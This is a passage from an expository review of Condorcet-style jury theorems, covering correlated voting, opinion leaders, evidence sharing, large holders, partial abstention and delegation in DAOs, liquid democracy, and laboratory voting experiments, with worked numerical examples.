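Misleading questions can also make accuracy rise and then fall as a group grows. Suppose the evidence is helpful on 70% of questions, and each voter is right on those with probability 0.7. On the other 30%, the evidence contains a misleading cue, and each voter is right with probability 0.4. The voters can't tell which kind of question they face.

| Voters | Accuracy on helpful questions | Accuracy on misleading questions | Overall accuracy |
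|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 | 0.681 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 | 0.719 |
| 23 | 0.979 | 0.164 | 0.734 |
| 51 | 0.999 | 0.074 | 0.721 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.706 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.700 |

The group is most accurate with 23 voters. At that size it is right on nearly all of the helpful questions, so adding voters can improve those results only slightly. It is also right on about one misleading question in six, because chance can still swing a small group's majority, and adding voters makes this less likely. If votes were independent, an average competence of 0.61 would make 23 voters right about 86% of the time and a very large crowd right almost always.

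The example comes from a model in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014). The two biologists wanted to know why many animals that decide together live in fairly small groups. In their model, a cue's reliability rises by a fixed amount on some occasions and falls by the same amount on others. If the reliability never falls below one half, larger groups are always better. If it does, a very large group is right only as often as the cue is helpful, and some finite size may do better. Larger groups were always better in only a minority of the conditions they modelled. That proportion depends on the range of conditions in the model and doesn't estimate how often real groups face misleading cues.

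The advantage of a moderate size may also be slight. In the example above, the advantage over an enormous group is about three percentage points. If only 10% of questions were misleading, the best size would be 43 and the advantage would be less than one point. To choose the best size, a group would have to know how often its questions are misleading, and a group that knew this could probably find a better remedy than excluding voters.

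Dietrich and Spiekermann have a theorem that identifies when larger groups keep improving despite shared causes. They start from a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions, independence and competence. Votes become independent only after one holds fixed everything that influences several voters at once, such as the evidence in front of them. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and voters then do worse than a coin flip. So independence is plausible when the evidence is held fixed, whereas competence is plausible as an average over the different evidence voters might see.

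Their solution, the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, replaces constant competence with a tendency to exceed one half. For any margin, competence must be at least as likely to be that far above one half as that far below it. Accuracy then never falls as the group grows from one odd size to a larger one, and it approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

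The 70/30 example violates this condition because competence is sometimes 0.4 but never 0.6. If competence on the helpful questions were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the condition would hold, and accuracy would rise steadily from 54% for one voter toward 70% as the group grew. Yet 23 of these voters would be right only 63% of the time, compared with 73% in the original example. The theorem guarantees that adding voters improves accuracy, but not that the group will be accurate.

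### How much correlation the jury theorem can survive

The simplest model of a shared source has an opinion leader. Each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, only voters who ignore the leader can be right, so each voter is right with probability (1 − π)*p*. A large majority will still overrule the leader's mistake if this exceeds one half, which means

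$$\pi < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

Below this limit, the group's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, even if the leader is always wrong. Above it, the group's accuracy approaches the leader's. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the model in 1989. In Kao and Couzin's other model, some animals use a landmark that all can see, while the rest use separate cues. That model leads to the same condition.

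Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a guarantee for finite groups. With two options, writing *d* for 2*p* − 1 and *q* for the leader's competence, the majority of *n* voters is right with probability at least

$$1-q\,e^{-\frac12 n d^2(1-\pi)^2}-(1-q)\,e^{-\frac12 n\left(d(1-\pi)-\pi\right)^2}$$

provided that π is below the limit. For 1,000 voters at 0.6 who follow an equally competent leader one time in ten, the guarantee is 0.98. Karge also shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². This makes it possible to state the limit as a correlation, which is sometimes startlingly low.

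| Competence of each voter | Highest tolerable chance of following the leader | Corresponding correlation | Corresponding effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 4.8% | 0.002 | 441 |
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 0.008 | 121 |
| 0.60 | 16.7% | 0.028 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 28.6% | 0.082 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 37.5% | 0.141 | 7 |

Condorcet's theorem seems to make weak voters reliable in large groups, but these groups are also the most vulnerable to correlation between votes. If each voter has a 0.525 probability of being right, the group can tolerate a correlation of about 0.002, which a researcher would struggle to distinguish from zero.

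These limits apply to one particular cause of correlation. Ladha (1992) asked how far average correlation, whatever its cause, can rise before a majority may stop beating its average member. For voters of equal competence, a bound of this kind follows from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. If the vote share has variance *V*, the chance that it falls to one half or below is at most *V*/(*V* + (*p* − ½)²). This is no greater than a single voter's chance of error, 1 − *p*, whenever

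$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \left(\frac{p}{p-\tfrac12}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side gives the effective numbers in the table. A group that meets the condition is at least as accurate as one of its members. A group that doesn't may still be accurate, like the first of the two large crowds above, but it can also do much worse than a single voter. Suppose everyone knows the answer to a quarter of the questions, and on the rest a slightly misleading cue makes each voter right with probability 0.48. A single voter is then right 61% of the time, while the majority vote of a very large group is right only 25% of the time.

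Pivato (2017) proved that large electorates can still find the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review this work and point out that the condition can hold when correlation is mostly local. For example, if voters who are each right with probability 0.525 belong to separate circles of 20, and each circle follows its own source, then 3,000 voters count as only 150 independent ones, and their majority is right with probability 0.73. With 3 million voters, the equivalent number is 150,000, and the majority is almost never wrong. Local sources therefore greatly reduce the number of independent votes, but they don't cap the accuracy that a growing electorate can reach. A source does cap accuracy if it reaches a fixed share of all voters and that share is above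 the limit for opinion leaders.

### Networks in which voters copy each other

A source's opinion can also spread through conversation. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models a population in which ordinary voters repeatedly copy someone chosen at random, either another ordinary voter or one of a few partisans who never change their minds. If α partisans support the right answer and β support the wrong one, then in the long run each ordinary voter is right with probability α/(α + β). As the number of ordinary voters grows, the share of them who are right keeps varying around this value, and its distribution approaches a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that a draw from this beta distribution exceeds one half.

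With three partisans for the right answer and two for the wrong one, each voter is right 60% of the time and the majority of a very large group is right 69% of the time. With thirty and twenty, individual accuracy is the same, but the majority is right 92% of the time. When the right side has more partisans, the majority is always more accurate than one voter, but adding more people who copy can't make it infallible. The correlation between two voters is 1/(α + β + 1), so the effective number of voters can't exceed the number of partisans plus one. With five partisans, that limit is six, even if a million people vote.

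In their 2026 paper, voters sometimes react against what they hear and adopt the opposite view. If the right side has more partisans and voters agree with what they hear more often than they oppose it, the majority is less accurate when voters also listen to one another than when they listen only to the partisans, though it is still more accurate than a single voter. With three partisans for the right side and two against, 501 voters, and one contrary reaction in twenty, the majority is right about 55% of the time with discussion and more than 99.9% of the time without it.

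In that model, any fixed rate of contrary reactions makes accuracy fall towards one half as the population grows. Voters hear the partisans less often, and every contrary reaction erases some of what voters have learned from the partisans. The average voter's edge over a coin flip then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, too fast for a larger electorate to compensate.

The shape of the network also affects accuracy. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each. Networks with a few highly connected people produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than random networks with the same number of contacts. Rings, where people talk only to their neighbours, produced less correlated votes and more accurate majorities.

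These results show what happens when discussion consists only of imitation. The ordinary voters have no evidence of their own and nobody gives reasons, so discussion only makes their votes more correlated. Finding out whether exchanging evidence works better requires a model in which voters have evidence to exchange.

### Jurors who exchange evidence

*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a jury that shares facts between votes. Suppose there are 100 relevant facts, of which 60 support the right option and 40 the wrong one. Each juror starts with the same odd number of facts, drawn at random, and favours the option that more of their facts support. The group then votes. Those who disagree with the result reveal all the facts they have for their own side, everyone updates their view, and the group votes again. This continues until nobody who disagrees has anything new to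 reveal.

In a very large group, the first vote is almost certainly right, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. What happens next depends on how much the jurors knew at the start:

- If they started with 39 facts or fewer, the discussion leads them to the wrong answer. The dissenters reveal all 40 facts for the wrong option. Nobody can have more than 39 for the right one, so everyone switches. The group is now unanimous, and the discussion stops before anyone has revealed a single fact for the right option.
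- If they started with between 41 and 63 facts, the majority switches to the wrong option, but a few lucky jurors still have more than 40 facts for the right one. They are now the dissenters, and they reveal all 60. Everyone then has the complete evidence and votes correctly.
- If they started with 69 facts or more, most jurors can absorb the 40 opposing facts without changing their minds, and the first majority stands.

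The theorem doesn't settle the cases of 65 and 67. Bauer and Haret think jurors who know too little are perhaps the more realistic case, since few people would examine two fifths of all the evidence before forming an opinion.

The harm comes from the rule about who speaks. If the majority also had to state its evidence, a large group would hear all 100 facts and reach the right answer however little each juror knew. The model also assumes that all facts are equally important and that jurors accept every one they hear. Even so, it gives a plausible reason why sharing true information could make a group's decisions worse, which is that members share only the evidence for one side.

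At one extreme Strnad describes, discussion spreads one item of evidence to every voter and leaves the others where they were, so that item outweighs the rest. At the other, discussion spreads every item to every voter. The votes become perfectly correlated, but this does no harm because each voter has all the evidence and can make the best decision alone. Correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a vote has gone wrong, since it also matters how much of the available evidence the voters share.

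### Weighting signals instead of people

In principle the cure is simple. The formula for optimal weights applies to any independent pieces of evidence, so a group can give each signal its optimal weight once, however many people have received it. Strnad suggests dividing that weight equally among the recipients. If *k* people received a signal that is right with probability *p*, each of them should cast

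$$\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

for the side that it supports.

Suppose ten members have read a security audit that is right 80% of the time, while 3,000 members, including those ten, have read a post that is right 52.5% of the time. The audit has a weight of 1.39 and the post 0.1, and each source's weight is split equally among its readers. Each reader of the audit therefore casts 0.139 for its conclusion, and each reader of the post casts about 0.00003 for the post's. If the two sources disagree, the audit wins by 1.39 to 0.1, as it should. If each member instead casts one full vote based on the better source they have read, the post wins by 2,990 to 10.

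No rule is more accurate than this one under Strnad's assumptions, but almost nobody could follow it. Voters would have to break down what they know into independent items, work out how reliable each item is, and find out how many other voters have received it. The last step may be the hardest, because someone who hears the same warning from three colleagues doesn't know whether all three examined the code or all three read the same message. An ordinary ballot doesn't help, because it records only which side a person chose, not their reasons.

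Strnad points out that software could in theory count each signal once if members reported every signal they had received and its reliability. Strnad mentions this mainly to show how much follows just from the model's generous assumptions about voters.

A rougher approach is to favour voters who bring evidence that nobody else has. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Each extra doctor adds new information, not just another interpretation of the same information, although something in the patient's physiology might still spoil all the tests. In a DAO, five members who each test an upgrade in their own way may be more useful than five hundred who read the same audit. The five hundred could still catch a mistake in the audit's reasoning, but if the audit didn't cover the faulty code, rereading it won't reveal the flaw.

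Delegation can reduce this double counting or make it worse, depending on whether the delegates themselves rely on different sources.

### When ignoring correlation improves a vote

People who treat repeated information as new usually become too confident. Levy and Razin (2015), in *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior, and Information Aggregation*, found that this mistake can improve election results. Overconfidence makes some voters act on their information instead of their political preferences.

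In a simple example, a study has a two-in-three chance of correctly identifying the better of two policies, and every voter reads two news reports about the study. Half of the voters lean towards one policy and half towards the other. Each would switch only if the odds favoured the other policy by more than 3 to 1.

Voters who realise that both reports describe one study put the odds at 2 to 1, so nobody switches. The vote splits evenly along political lines, and the result is right half the time. Voters who mistake the reports for two independent studies multiply the odds to get 4 to 1. They all vote for the policy the study supports, and the result is right two thirds of the time. If different voters had read about different studies, a large electorate would almost always have been right.

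The benefit arises because two errors offset each other. The voters give their political leanings more weight than a group interested only in accuracy would want, and their overconfidence in the evidence compensates for this. Levy and Razin therefore find that the improvement depends on how preferences are distributed across the electorate. It cannot occur in Strnad's model, where every voter already cares only about the right answer.

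Even when voters have no political leanings, double counting is harmful if the evidence conflicts. If the same voters also read an independent study that favoured the other policy at odds of 3 to 1, they should side with that study. Those who counted the first study twice would weigh 4 to 1 against 3 to 1 and choose the policy more likely to be wrong.

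## Theory: what happens when one voter or delegate has too much weight

A large holder can affect a vote much as a popular post does, because one judgement moves many votes at once. Strnad illustrates the danger with a hypothetical DAO that has 30,000 votes. Three thousand members have one vote each and are each right with probability 0.525, independently of one another. A single holder has the other 27,000 votes and is right with probability 0.731. If everyone casts all their votes, the holder decides alone and the DAO is right with probability 0.731. If the holder casts only 10 votes, the DAO is right with probability 0.997.

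The holder's optimal weight is 1 and each small member's is 0.1, so the holder should have ten times the weight of a small member. The holder knows more than any other member, but much less than all 3,000 combined.

### How small a share is enough

This holder has 90% of the votes, but a holder with 9% would do almost as much damage. In the table, all 3,000 small members vote, and the number of votes the holder casts varies from row to row.

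| Votes the holder casts | Share of all votes cast | Collective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| 50 | 1.6% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 150 | 4.8% | 0.87 |
| 200 | 6.3% | 0.78 |
| 300 | 9.1% | 0.73 |
| 27,000 | 90% | 0.73 |

As with the followers of the post, a modest block can decide the vote because the other voters split almost evenly. Their expected lead for the right answer is only 150 votes, and chance typically moves it by about 55 votes either way. When the holder is wrong, a block of 150 votes gives each answer about an even chance of winning, and with a block of 300 the wrong answer nearly always wins.

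A larger electorate doesn't necessarily help if the holder's share stays the same. A member who copies an opinion leader adds a vote to the leader's block, just as a holder adds one by buying a token, so the limits for opinion leaders in the previous section also apply to a holder's share of the votes cast. If the other voters are each right with probability 0.525, a large enough number of them will almost always outvote a mistaken holder who has less than 4.8% of the votes. If the holder has more than that, the group's accuracy approaches the holder's own as the electorate grows.

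The danger is much smaller if there are two large holders who judge independently. Adding a second holder with 300 votes and the same competence of 0.731 raises accuracy from 0.73 to 0.93. When the two holders disagree, their votes cancel out and the small members decide.

### Casting only some of one's votes

Strnad's preferred remedy is partial abstention, in which people cast only some of the votes they hold. If voters are independent, the method has three steps:

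1. The members agree on a reference number *R*, the amount of optimal weight that each vote cast will stand for.
2. Each member works out their own optimal weight, *w*, from their competence.
3. Each member casts *w*/*R* votes and withholds the rest.

In the example, *R* is 0.1, so each small member casts one vote and the large holder casts ten. Each member's votes are then proportional to their optimal weight, so the result is as accurate as possible no matter how unequally the tokens were distributed.

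*R* must be high enough that nobody needs more votes than they have. Members can't calculate the minimum without knowing everyone's competence and holdings, but a higher number works equally well if votes can be divided into small fractions. Strnad suggests giving every member one divisible vote and setting *R* to a number such as 20. Only someone with an optimal weight above 20 would then have too little influence, and a voter that good is wrong about twice in a billion decisions.

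Members still have to know their own competence, which is hard to learn from a short record. They must also want the right answer more than they want to win. If they share sources, each must know how many others received the same information. An overconfident small holder casts too many votes, and so does someone who ignores the scheme.

The task is easier for a single large holder. In the table, casting anywhere from 0 to 50 votes gives an accuracy of at least 0.99, so this holder could abstain with almost no loss of accuracy. The holder needs to know that the other members are numerous and mostly independent, but doesn't need a precise estimate of their own competence.

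Partial abstention also leaves most votes unused. In the example, only 3,010 of the 30,000 are cast, which could fall short of a quorum. An attacker with 3,011 votes could then outvote everyone else combined, unless the large holder noticed in time to cast the unused votes. Strnad suggests that the voting software could leave less room for malice by dividing the unused votes among those who voted, in proportion to the votes they cast. That could satisfy a quorum, but it would leave everyone's share unchanged, as Strnad's own analysis of abstention implies, so it couldn't change who wins.

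### Why a large shareholder might hold back

Companies have long had some shareholders with far more votes than others. In a representative sample of US public companies, 96% had at least one blockholder, usually defined as someone with at least 5% of the shares, and the largest blockholder's stake averaged 26%. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2017) cite these figures in *Blockholder Voting* and ask whether such a shareholder would choose to withhold votes.

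Their model has one blockholder and many shareholders with one vote each. All of them want the decision that makes the company more valuable, and each receives a private signal about which decision that is. The blockholder's signal is at least as reliable as anyone else's. If she has more votes than its reliability justifies, then in the best equilibrium she casts only the justified number and everyone else votes on their own signal. (In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.) She holds back without a rule requiring it, because giving her signal too much weight would lower the value of her own shares.

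She may also have too few votes. Suppose she has two votes and is right with probability 0.85, while nine other shareholders each have one vote and are right with probability 0.6. Given her accuracy, she should have about four votes.

| What the nine shareholders do | Collective accuracy |
|---|---|
| All vote on their own signals | 0.838 |
| All abstain | 0.850 |
| Two copy the blockholder's announced vote and seven use their own signals | 0.858 |

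Copying improves the result because it gives good information the weight it lacked. But the shareholders have to arrange for exactly two people to copy, which is harder than having one blockholder withhold votes. They also have less reason to do this in a large company, because with 99 small shareholders instead of nine, accuracy is already about 0.98 when everyone votes on their own signal.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro show why a blockholder who won't use all her votes might still keep the spare shares. Buyers can't see whether she has studied the question, and they may take a sale as a sign that she hasn't. They would then pay less for the shares, since a badly informed blockholder makes the company's decisions worse.

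The model assumes that everyone knows how reliable everyone else's information is, and the analysis concentrates on the best of many possible equilibria. Both choices favour good outcomes, so the result shows that an unbiased large holder can have a selfish reason to hold back, but not that large holders usually do. A holder with a conflict of interest would have less reason to do so.

### The case for large holders

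Large holders have more reason than small ones to study a proposal, and they can afford to hire someone to examine the code. But even a holder of 40% of the tokens will spend less on this than would be best for the group, because that holder pays the whole bill and gets less than half of the benefit.

Voting rules can affect a blockholder's incentive to become informed. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro consider a rule that makes her vote all her shares in line with her information. This wastes other people's information if she has too many votes. But she can no longer abstain to limit the harm from her own ignorance, so she may decide to become informed. The incentive weakens if she can sell her shares instead. In the version published three years later, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2020) conclude that bans on abstention make it harder to pool information but may encourage blockholders to acquire it.

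Strnad adds that one large holder can correct for having too much weight more easily than thousands of small holders can. The large holder in the example only has to cast fewer votes. If the small holders had too much weight instead, most of them would have to cut back their voting together, and each would have little reason to find out by how much.

A large holder can also make a group's decisions more accurate when other members rely on a shared source. In Strnad's example, the small members are so accurate together because they are independent. Suppose instead that some of the 3,000 follow a post that is right with probability 0.525. Once more than about 150 of them (one in twenty) follow it, the majority of the 3,000 is less accurate than the large holder deciding alone. Whether a large holder should hold back therefore depends on how the others formed their opinions, which can't be determined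 from the vote totals.

Letting the best-informed voter decide alone is optimal if that voter's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. This condition is hard to meet when there are many independent voters. If the others are each right with probability 0.525, a holder who is right with probability 0.731 should decide alone only if there are at most ten others. The limit rises to 45 for a holder with probability 0.99 and to 69 for one with probability 0.999.

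But a rule can fall short of the optimum by very little. If one holder decides alone, the group's accuracy is below the optimum by at most that holder's chance of being wrong. For a holder with an accuracy of 0.999, that is a tenth of a percentage point, which may be acceptable if it saves thousands of people the trouble of voting. For a holder with an accuracy of 0.731, the loss could be as much as 27 points. The case for letting a large holder decide thus depends on how accurate that holder is, and a large stake is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

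### Giving votes to independent delegates

A large token holder may not trust the other voters but also not want to decide the outcome alone. Strnad proposes that such a holder give its votes to carefully chosen delegates who are free to vote as they like. The holder's stake gives it a reason to choose well, and the delegates can bring knowledge that no existing member has.

If the holder of 27,000 votes divides them equally among nine independent delegates who are each as competent as the holder, accuracy rises from 0.731 to 0.935. With ten delegates, it rises to 0.97 because the small members settle every tie. Delegates less competent than the holder can also help. Nine who are each right 65% of the time raise accuracy to 0.83.

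If the small members vote independently, this is still less accurate than the 0.997 the holder can achieve by abstaining. But it is much safer if their votes are correlated, because the nine stronger delegates keep accuracy at about 0.92 even if all 3,000 follow the same post.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a programme that resembles this proposal. It has delegated a large part of its tokens in several DAOs to non-profits, start-ups, university groups and prominent community members, some of whom own no tokens in those projects. Strnad thinks the firm is probably good at choosing delegates, but warns that they may vote to please it if they hope to keep their position. If they do, the nine votes in the example would again be copies of a single vote. A long fixed-term contract would reduce this pressure, but it wouldn't stop delegates from wanting a renewal.

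Small holders could try to copy the arrangement by electing a manager to select delegates for them. Strnad points out that the same problem would arise in choosing the manager, because each holder would have little reason to study the candidates.

### When everyone delegates to the best voter

Delegation can also create a whale. In another of Strnad's examples, the 3,000 members, who are each right with probability 0.525, have one vote each, and an expert who is right with probability 0.731 has ten. These votes are exactly proportional to the optimal weights, and the group's accuracy is 0.997. If each member then delegates to someone more competent, the expert ends up with all 3,010 votes, and the group's accuracy falls to the expert's own, 0.731.

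Each of these transfers replaces a vote that is right 52.5% of the time with one that is right 73.1% of the time, but it also replaces an independent opinion with another copy of the expert's. The group's accuracy falls long before everyone delegates. It is still above 0.99 if 1% of the members delegate, but it drops to 0.83 at 5% and 0.73 at 10%.

The problem is sending all the votes to one person. If the 3,000 members spread their votes evenly over 40 independent delegates, each right with probability 0.731, the group's accuracy is 0.999, slightly better than when all the members vote directly. Strnad therefore advises holders to divide their votes among several delegates in proportion to the delegates' optimal weights, and to keep some if they have information of their own. The usual limit of one delegate per wallet makes it harder to split votes this way.

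Delegating well requires more knowledge than abstaining. To be certain of improving the result by delegating, Strnad's holder would usually need to know who will vote, how many votes each will cast and how competent each is. Other people may also be changing their delegations at the same time. Abstaining, by contrast, leaves the other voters' relative weights unchanged.

### An impossibility result and a vote cap

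Under liquid democracy, delegates can pass on the votes they receive, so long chains of delegation may end with one person. The German Pirate Party used such a system, and *Der Spiegel* reported that a linguistics professor had received so many delegations that the professor's vote was "like a decree". In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) asked whether any way of delegating could guarantee better decisions than direct voting.

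"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" favors delegation by assuming that people delegate only to acquaintances who are more competent than they are by at least a fixed margin. It sets two modest requirements. *Positive gain* means that for every sufficiently large number of voters, there is some electorate of that size in which delegation raises accuracy by at least a fixed amount. *Do no harm* means that the largest loss of accuracy in any electorate of a given size approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

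Their theorem states that no local method of delegation can meet both requirements. A method is local if each person decides knowing only who their acquaintances are and which of them are more competent, not how many votes anyone else is receiving. The simplest example is a network in which everyone knows one central person, who is right with probability 0.8, while everyone else is right with probability two thirds. A large group that votes directly is almost always right, but if everyone delegates to the central person, the group is right only 80% of the time.

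A more cautious rule might tell people not to delegate when they have only one suitable acquaintance. The proof shows why such rules don't help:

1. A method that ever improves on direct voting must sometimes tell people to delegate. There must then be some situation, such as having 3 better-informed acquaintances out of 20, in which a person delegates with a fixed positive probability.
2. One can construct a network in which a great many people are in exactly that situation and all have the same three better-informed acquaintances.
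3. One can also choose everyone's competence so that direct voting is almost always right, but only by a narrow margin. When the three popular delegates are all wrong, the votes they have received are then enough to reverse the result.

As the electorate grows, the loss with *k* popular delegates who are each right with probability *p* approaches (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This is 20 percentage points for one delegate who is right 80% of the time, but less than one point for three such delegates. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every network, but it doesn't show that delegation usually does serious harm.

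Kahng and colleagues also give a method that does meet both requirements, as long as nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1. A central program finds the person whom the most voters would accept as a delegate, gives that person votes up to a cap, removes everyone involved and repeats. The cap must rise as the electorate grows, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. This doesn't set an exact cap for a given electorate, but for a million voters the square root is only 3.7. Strnad notes that each delegate could then represent only a handful of people.

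The cap needed for the proof may be much stricter than a real organisation requires. In the example with 40 delegates, each has 75 votes and the group is right 99.9% of the time. This accuracy depends on no delegate having many more votes than the others.

### Conditions under which delegation helps

The harmful networks in the impossibility proof need careful design, and defenders of delegation reply that real ones may look quite different. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, use another name for liquid democracy and a model in which anyone may delegate to anyone else. Chance decides who delegates to whom, with probabilities that depend on competence. They prove that delegation does no harm in a large electorate if two conditions almost always hold:

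- The largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the electorate, so that it becomes a vanishing share of the total.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount.

Under the first condition, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to its expected value, even though some people cast many votes. Under the second, this expected share is clearly higher with delegation than without it. So either the share is clearly above one half with delegation, and the group is almost always right, or it is clearly below one half without delegation, and direct voting is almost always wrong anyway. In both cases, delegation can't do noticeable harm.

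Three patterns of delegation meet both conditions. People may delegate with a fixed probability to a random person more competent than they are. They may choose a delegate completely at random, so long as less competent people are more likely to delegate. Or they may delegate with a fixed probability and slightly favour competent people as delegates. In these models, nobody has to measure competence exactly, and no central program has to enforce a cap.

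This result depends on the group being large. Suppose 10,000 voters have an average competence of 0.52, so their direct vote is almost certain to be right. If delegation raises average competence to 0.56 but gives 100 delegates 100 votes each, accuracy falls to about 0.89, because the group now depends on 100 judgements instead of 10,000. With a million voters and 10,000 such delegates, the group is almost always right again.

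Concentration also depends strongly on how many people delegate. When people choose at random among those more competent than themselves, the expected number of votes that reach the most competent person grows roughly as *n*<sup>*q*</sup>, where *n* is the number of voters and *q* the probability of delegating. In an electorate of 3,000, Halpern and colleagues' formula gives about 60 votes if half the people delegate, 440 if three quarters do, and 1,400, or 47% of the total, if nine tenths do. In that last case, the share eventually becomes small as the electorate grows, but it is still 23% with 3 million voters.

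The reply also shows how much the benefits of delegation depend on weak voters. The theorem's largest gains, from almost always wrong to almost always right, occur when delegation raises average competence from below one half to above it. In Strnad's model, no voter's competence is below one half. If average competence stays a fixed distance above one half, a large electorate of independent voters is almost always right without delegation, so delegation adds almost nothing except saving people's time.

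The balance changes again if votes are correlated. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) adapts the two requirements to that case and lets researchers apply them separately for each value of a signal, as well as on average. If the 3,000 followers of a single post all delegate to the expert, average accuracy rises from 0.525 to 0.731, because they had no independent opinions to lose. But delegating lowers the chance of a correct decision from 1 to 0.731 when the post is right, and raises it from 0 to 0.731 when the post is wrong.

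Voting records are needed to tell whether real delegation stays dispersed. Strnad warns that who appears on a prominent menu of delegates, and whether each delegate's votes are limited, can greatly affect the result. If most holders choose from the top of the same list, their choices won't be scattered as they are in Halpern and colleagues' model.

### Why token weights can discourage truthful votes

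With partial abstention, people can correct their weight by changing how many votes they cast. If the ballot asks for a number, they can do it by changing the number they report. Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, studied online platforms whose users rate the quality of something, such as a news source. The platform averages the ratings, weighted by tokens. The tokens are worth more when the average is accurate, so every user wants an accurate average, but not necessarily an honest rating from each person.

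Two users both start with an expected quality of 1. Each then receives a private signal that is about as reliable as this starting estimate, and both signals are 4. Seeing only their own signal, each user estimates the quality at 2.5. With both signals, the best estimate is 3.

| | User with 20% of tokens | User with 80% of tokens | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
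| Strategic ratings | 6 | 2.25 | 3 |

The small user exaggerates to make up for having little weight, and the large user understates. If everyone adjusts this way, the platform makes the best possible use of its users' information. But users must know one another's reliability and reason correctly about what the others will do. A single honest user prevents the best result, and accuracy falls further as more users are honest. The individual ratings would also mislead anyone who reads them, since one user has reported 6 while believing 2.5.

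Token weights only partly explain this. With equal weights, both strategic users would report 3, which isn't their honest belief either. They adjust their reports because each honest rating already leans towards the shared starting point, so an average of several leans towards it too much. Unequal tokens make the adjustments larger and different for each user.

Tsoukalas and Falk prove that equal weights are at least as accurate as token weights when users are honest and equally well informed, and that the advantage of equal weights grows as holdings become more unequal. If one of two users is better informed, token weights can be more accurate, but only if that user's share of the tokens is above half and not too large. In their example, the share must be between 50% and just under 90%, which covers about 40% of all possible divisions. When token weights are more accurate, the margin is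 usually smaller than when they are less accurate.

In the model, users with more tokens work harder to improve their information, but only because they own a larger share of the value of an accurate result. They would work just as hard if every user's rating had the same weight. Their extra effort is therefore a reason to let people own large stakes, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them votes in proportion. Equal weights are hard to enforce, however, because one person can open many wallets.

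Tsoukalas and Falk caution that their model suits estimates of quality or amounts of money better than yes-or-no decisions. In a yes-or-no vote, a well-informed small holder can't exaggerate, because they can do no more than cast all their votes. A large holder can still withhold votes, so only holders with too much weight can correct the imbalance on their own.

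## Laboratory experiments on abstaining, delegating and following others

In theory, weak voters do no harm if they abstain, and delegation does little harm if people use it sparingly. To see whether people do either, economists have paid volunteers to vote on questions whose answers the experimenters know.

### The swing voter's curse

The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) that an uninformed voter may do better to abstain, even if voting takes no time or money and the voter wants the right answer to win. They considered only the cases in which that one vote changes the result, since the voter's choice doesn't matter otherwise.

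If one member of a three-person committee knows the right answer and the other two know nothing, the committee is always right when the two uninformed members abstain. If one of them guesses instead, a correct guess changes nothing, but half the time the guess is wrong and produces a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the committee's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75.

The model also includes partisans, who vote for the same option whatever the facts. If two partisans who always vote for option A join this committee, the two uninformed members should both vote for B. They have no reason to think B is right, but their votes cancel the partisans' votes and leave the decision to the informed member.

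Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) tested the model in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, using committees of fewer than ten voters. The voters acted as if they understood the curse, though they didn't adjust to it fully and some adjusted more than others. Turnout, margins of victory and the efficiency of the decisions still came close to the model's predictions.

The group loses no information when a voter who knows nothing abstains, but deciding whether to abstain is harder for voters who know a little. The table shows two committees of three, each with one member better informed than the other two.

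| Better-informed member | Each of the other two | Accuracy if all vote | Accuracy if only the better-informed member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.816 | 0.950 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.741 | 0.700 |

The two weaker members should abstain in the first committee and vote in the second. But in both committees, each does best to abstain if the other abstains and vote if the other votes. If the other abstains, a vote can only create a tie against someone who knows more. If the other votes, abstaining can leave a tie to a coin toss, which is less likely to be right than a weaker member's vote. A committee can therefore get stuck in the worse of the two patterns, because no member can improve the result alone.

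Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide?*, gave committees this kind of choice. When the gap in information was large, most groups settled on the better pattern, with the weaker members abstaining. When the gap was smaller and the group would have done best with everyone voting, many of the weaker members still abstained. In the second committee above, that mistake would lower accuracy by four percentage points.

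People don't always abstain too much, however. Mengel and Rivas (2017) ran a more complicated experiment in which one answer was more likely than the other from the start. According to Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, subjects abstained too little, and some of their choices looked random. People seem to understand that they should defer to someone who knows far more, but they are worse at judging when a small amount of knowledge is worth adding.

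### Delegation with known competences

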